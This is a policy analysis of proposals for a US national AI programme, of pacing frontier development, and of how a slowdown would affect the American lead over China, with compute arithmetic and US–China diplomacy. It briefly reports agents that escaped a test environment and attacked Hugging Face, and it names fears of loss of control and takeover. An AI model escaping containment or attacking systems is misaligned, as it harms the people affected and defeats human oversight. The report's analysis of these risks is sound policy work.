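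Resilience makes an attack less useful, but Beijing would have just as much reason to fear an American victory. Frelinger and Mueller therefore also warn against treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest. In an interview for RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said there are many opportunities for misunderstanding because the competition is about expectations. A programme that promised better security would cause less alarm than one that promised dominance, although Beijing might not believe the promise.

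If OpenAI were about to build superintelligence on its own, China would have much the same reason to sabotage the work as if the government were building it. But a national programme with military leaders would be harder to dismiss as a business venture, and a Chinese attack on it would be an attack on the American state.

### Seven hurdles

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that considers human extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. They assume that the programme would race to build advanced AI and then establish American control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to do seven things:

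- keep its lead over other countries
- stop advanced AI from reaching terrorists
- avoid war
- keep making progress despite possible limits in hardware or software
- avoid building AI that escapes human control
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage over other countries
- avoid a seizure of power by people in the government

Barnett and Scher think some of these look so difficult that starting the project would be unacceptably dangerous. Some also conflict with each other. Faster work helps keep the lead but leaves less time to make the system safe. Using the lead to control other countries' AI development would give them a strong reason to fight.

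They compared the programme with three other situations. In a light-touch world, companies lead and governments intervene little. In a world of sabotage threats, countries slow one another down, much as in MAIM. The last is a coordinated global halt, which is their preferred choice. These are their risk ratings:

| Situation | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harm from authoritarian rule or bad values |
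|---|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The comparison with the light-touch world is the most useful because that world is closest to what the United States has now. A national programme would reduce misuse, since the government could apply safeguards in one place and keep dangerous models out of circulation, but it would increase the risks of war and oppressive government. The rating for loss of control would stay the same.

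These ratings are judgements, and "high" can cover a wide range. If centralising cut the chance of losing control from 60 percent to 30 percent, both figures might be rated high even though the risk had halved. A merged project's safety work might produce such an improvement, though nobody has shown that it would. A more modest programme that only protected American models and tested them carefully would also face fewer obstacles, because it would not need to dominate other countries. A global halt has the best ratings in the table, but Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement.

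### Does the comparison with the atomic bomb help?

The nuclear analogy supports the worry that one person could have too much power, but it does not show that government control would fix the problem. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. A national AI programme that copied the American nuclear system would move power from several chief executives to one president.

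Gibbons also notes that a president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, whereas a company that releases an AI model may cause harm through what the model's users do later. Nuclear technology has no equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool that people can improve and use for almost anything. To make AI safe, the government would therefore have to guard the laboratories and also decide who could use the finished models and for what.

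In the Financial Times version of his column, Tooze added that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the threat to humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. If superintelligence is as dangerous as many of its developers think, a programme to build it would face a threat to humanity from the start. The Manhattan Project's success is therefore weak evidence that a hurried AI programme would be safe.

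Tooze mainly objects that AI is a commercial product whose developers increasingly rely on Wall Street for money. A supporter of nationalisation could reply that the government should remove this commercial pressure. But Tooze also describes what followed the Manhattan Project, citing a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. A national AI programme could create similar companies with an interest in exaggerating the threat from China.

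Participants at a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025 were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that the original depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance, and that AI research today has none of these. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they considered a centralised effort to build AGI infeasible and potentially counterproductive. "Infeasible" seems too strong, because although the government could not monopolise AI research, it could try to bring together the few companies that own much of the computing power needed for frontier models. The participants preferred a coordination centre for AI risks, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would collect information and prepare for emergencies without directing development.

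### Keeping options open

RAND proposed a broader alternative in September 2026. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose a final strategy for superintelligence, and that committing too early or too late would rule out good options. Chessen had earlier co-written the proposal for an Apollo-style programme.

He examined seven possible strategies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises them:

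| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing, incident reports and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above agreed limits, with checks on compliance |
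| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe as well as useful |

Most proposals for a national programme are closest to a strategy of dominance, but a government project could also be part of co-development. With the same budget, a government laboratory could share safety research with China or try to sabotage Chinese laboratories.

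The government would not have to choose among the seven now. It would start paying for things that are useful under several of them, in four areas:

- Living with advanced AI. This includes safety research, tools that help people stay in charge, and ways to share the benefits and prepare society for disruption.
- AI security. The government would learn to assess frontier AI and computing power at home and abroad. It would also develop technology for checking compliance with agreements, and train regulators.
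- National security agencies. They would change how they work so that they could respond to AI and use it well.
- The ability to respond. Decision-makers would get better information and emergency plans, and the public would learn more about AI.

A moratorium or a joint project with China would need technology for checking compliance, which would also help the US government see whether a foreign programme was a threat. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the government to invest in this technology. Merging the laboratories, by contrast, would be hard to reverse if the government later chose another strategy.

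Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly speeds up AI development. He compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes. The comparison leaves out the government's model testing and similar work, but much more money does go into building AI than into controlling it. Anthropic does safety research and could benefit if the government spent more on it, so Clark isn't neutral about the plan.

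Keeping options open is also risky, because if danger arrives quickly, a government that has spent years preparing may still lack the authority to act. The approach would be more useful if it specified in advance what evidence should lead to a decision. For example, the president might ask Congress for emergency powers if AI began to do most AI research without people, or if reliable intelligence revealed a Chinese crash programme.

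### Would better evidence about China settle the argument?

Chessen's strategy leaves five uncertainties open. Facts about China bear on some of them much more than on others.

| Uncertainty | Why it matters for a national programme | How much facts about China could settle |
|---|---|---|
| How close is dangerous AI? | If it is close, extra time is worth more than extra speed | Very little |
| Can people live safely with advanced AI? | If they can't, success would be a disaster for the country that built it | Almost nothing |
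| Can countries agree to hold back? | If they can, a race is unnecessary | A good deal, including whether Beijing wants an agreement and would allow inspections |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | If not, coming first is worth less | Some, including how quickly China could copy an American breakthrough |
| Can one country stop another's programme? | If so, threats of sabotage are credible | Some, including how well China could protect its data centres and replace American chips |

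If American spies proved that China had a secret crash programme and was six months behind, the case for urgency would be much stronger. But Katzke and Futerman would still worry that an American race could cause a war, and Barnett and Scher would still doubt that anyone could control the resulting AI.

If US intelligence agencies proved that China had no national programme to build advanced AI and did not want one, the United States would have little reason to race. But criminals could still steal models, and a few chief executives would continue to make decisions that affected everyone. A national programme focused on security and public control might therefore still be worth considering.

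People could agree on every risk and still disagree about whose safety counts. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent suffering, and reasons that depend on a person's role, such as an American official's special duty to protect Americans. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and that no argument could remove the tension between them.

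A hypothetical programme reduces the chance of Chinese domination by 5 percentage points but raises the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 point. An official who counts only American lives and regards domination as a quarter as bad as death would support it, because the benefit (5 × 0.25 = 1.25) is greater than the harm (1).

The second person counts everyone equally. If the programme would spare only Americans from domination, it would help about 4 percent of the world's people, so the benefit falls to 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.05. The harm is still 1, so she opposes the programme. She would support it only if it spared more than 80 percent of humanity.

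## Would the United States lose its lead if it slowed down?

American companies could probably slow down by a few months and stay ahead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. But the political debate of 2026 mostly started from the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed whatever the United States did.

### Amodei's rule and Sacks's remark

The size of the US lead over China became a policy question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels would let researchers greatly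 reduce such dangers.

But in a passage that Qian quotes, he also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, estimated much the same gap but saw less room for delay. He said in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". He was warning against overregulation, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks had also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which could shorten the US lead.

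Amodei thinks the United States can use its lead to make time for safety, while Sacks would use none of it that way. A bigger lead might not settle their disagreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump claiming a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and still refusing to put on "brakes". Qian found in Washington that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough.

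In November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his rule, that lead would give him at most one year of the "year or two" he wants. To get the rest, he would widen the lead with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has to be careful, because Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones.

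The rule also leaves something out. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is the gap there would be if the United States slowed down. Their point fits into a simple sum:

new lead = old lead − months the US gives up + months China loses as a result

Amodei's rule covers the case in which China loses nothing. In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined how much China would lose under two kinds of slowdown.

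### Limits on compute or automated research

In the first scenario, American companies accept limits on the compute they use for development, or on how much of the research they let AI do. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The main reason is that each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute costs fairly little time. By the formula derived earlier from the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American compute costs 3.25 months. If China lost nothing, a lead of seven months would shrink to 3.75. But Chinese laboratories would also have weaker American models to learn from. If distillation still closed half of the lead that compute provides, they would lose about 1.6 months themselves:

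7 − 3.25 + 1.6 = 5.35 months

This works only if the limit is a share of a growing total. If Congress froze American compute at a fixed level, Chinese laboratories would narrow the gap with every chip they added, and a 16-fold American advantage would be gone once their compute had doubled four times.

Limits on automated research affect the speed of progress more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

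The time lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If researchers use the old model for 90 days when the new one would have made them 20 percent faster, they lose 15 days, because they could have done the same work in 75. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 45 days. The speed limit therefore causes little delay while self-improvement is weak and much more once it is strong, which is when Amodei most wants the limit. Losing 45 days in each of four generations would add up to six months and use up nearly the whole US lead, unless China slowed down too.

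Chinese laboratories would not have to obey the limit, and they have concentrated on copying programming ability, the skill that matters most for automating research. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million suspicious exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and it focused on coding by AI agents.

An automated researcher still needs chips to run on and to experiment with. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor. With equally good models, he expects the American laboratory to work only about 1.9 times as fast, because some research steps have to wait for others. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

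Parrack also questions how much pacing would slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, pacing would lose less time than the calculation assumes.

He lists the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By his figures, four equal Chinese laboratories, if merged, would have slightly more compute than a single leading American laboratory. The US government would then need some way to pool chips too, or at least the legal power to do so in an emergency.

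### Holding models back before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. Chinese developers, who learn from those models, have to wait longer for them.

ChinaTalk's illustration assumes that China gains about six months by following the leader. If American companies delay releasing their models by an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of new models to copy, and the American lead may hardly change. The table applies this to an American model finished in January, assuming that companies currently release models as soon as they are finished and that China is seven months behind.

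| | American release | China matches it | Lead among released models | Lead counting unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | January | August | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, China unaffected | July | August | 1 month | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses six months | July | February | 7 months | 13 months |

The benefit of holding back a model runs out after about half a year. If China would need 13 to 14 months to build an equivalent with no American model to follow, an American model held back for a year would reach customers only a month or two before the Chinese one.

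American companies would lose revenue during a release delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. More seriously, a delay does nothing about dangers inside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so a later release date would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk does not count delaying releases as pacing, because abilities keep growing at the same rate, but the two approaches can be combined.

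Some evidence already suggests that Chinese laboratories slow down when they have less to copy. According to a Reuters report relayed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and an unnamed insider blamed this partly on better American defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Neither company has confirmed this, and Zhipu did release a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, that same week.

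In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects less distillation to slow updates of existing models first, because developers use copied answers mainly in the later stages of training. He expects less compute to do more to delay flagship models, which need enormous pre-training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can handle such runs.

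### What would break the argument

ChinaTalk's case for slowing down depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody steals the weights. A Chinese laboratory that stole a model during a six-month delay would have it before American customers did. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" for this reason, though he adds that pacing would give companies time to improve their security.
- China's progress really does depend on following. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in design. If it is right, and other laboratories are like it, China would lose less than six months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying and innovation "probably" cannot make up for a large shortage of compute, but it also gives an awkward example. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less compute.
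- All the leading American companies take part. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November, but Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Chinese developers could simply copy those.
- Copying is still possible when the delay begins. If American companies have already stopped most distillation, holding models back cannot take the same six months away from China again. The United States would have a larger lead to spend, but a release delay would use up more of it.
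- Chip controls hold. Rhodium's estimates of the American compute advantage in 2030 range from threefold to 17-fold.

The argument also does not apply to a complete stop. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models that American companies had already released, and would catch up in about seven months, or perhaps nine if ChinaTalk is right about how much those companies have built but not released. Amodei's simple rule is close to correct for a complete stop.

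### Would full self-improvement make a small lead decisive?

These calculations all assume that a month's lead is always worth the same. That might stop being true if AI could build its successors without human help. If the research ability of AI triples every year, a country six months behind has models 1.7 times weaker (the square root of 3). If self-improvement raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, the same six-month gap would make its models ten times weaker.

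People disagree about whether such a gap would be decisive. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tough technology controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage and that full self-improvement may be only months away. On the other side, Jensen Huang and others regard self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued for a decisive lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that superintelligence will bring a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because two countries in a close race would both abandon caution. This argument supports building up a lead, but also using some of it for safety, because the lead doesn't make anyone safer unless it is used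 that way.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a slightly better model leads to military domination. An army also needs factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies, and China is strong in several of these.

A third view is that the number of AI systems a country can run matters more than a few months' difference in quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued for this before full self-improvement became a common worry. Parrack puts the overall American advantage in compute at nine to one. If China spent half of its compute on research and an American laboratory matched that, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else:

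(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

That is reassuring if models of similar quality compete in large numbers, but less so if one new model can do what no number of older ones could, as people who fear a decisive lead expect. Nobody has yet observed full self-improvement, so neither side can cite a real case. But the dispute affects when slowing down is risky. The United States could probably make up time lost while people still do most of the research, but it might not recover from the same delay just as full self-improvement begins.

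### What an agreement with China would change

If China agreed to slow down by as much as the United States, a seven-month US lead would stay at seven months however long the slowdown lasted. Without an agreement, a one-year US delay would cut that lead to about one month, even if having less to copy set China back six months.

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the exchanges would cover testing models before release, keeping AI under human control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

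The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, with Xi calling for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

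Neither promise would slow the development of a new model. At the regional summit in Shenzhen that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Sacks, who had favoured opening talks in May, expected them to be "a little bit limited" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

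Amodei wants both an agreement with China and strict chip controls, but the controls make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing dismissed his September essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington released its rule on rented chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. The rule may give the United States more time to slow down on its own, but it also gives Beijing a reason to see American talk of safety as a way of holding China back. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with the chip dispute still unresolved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
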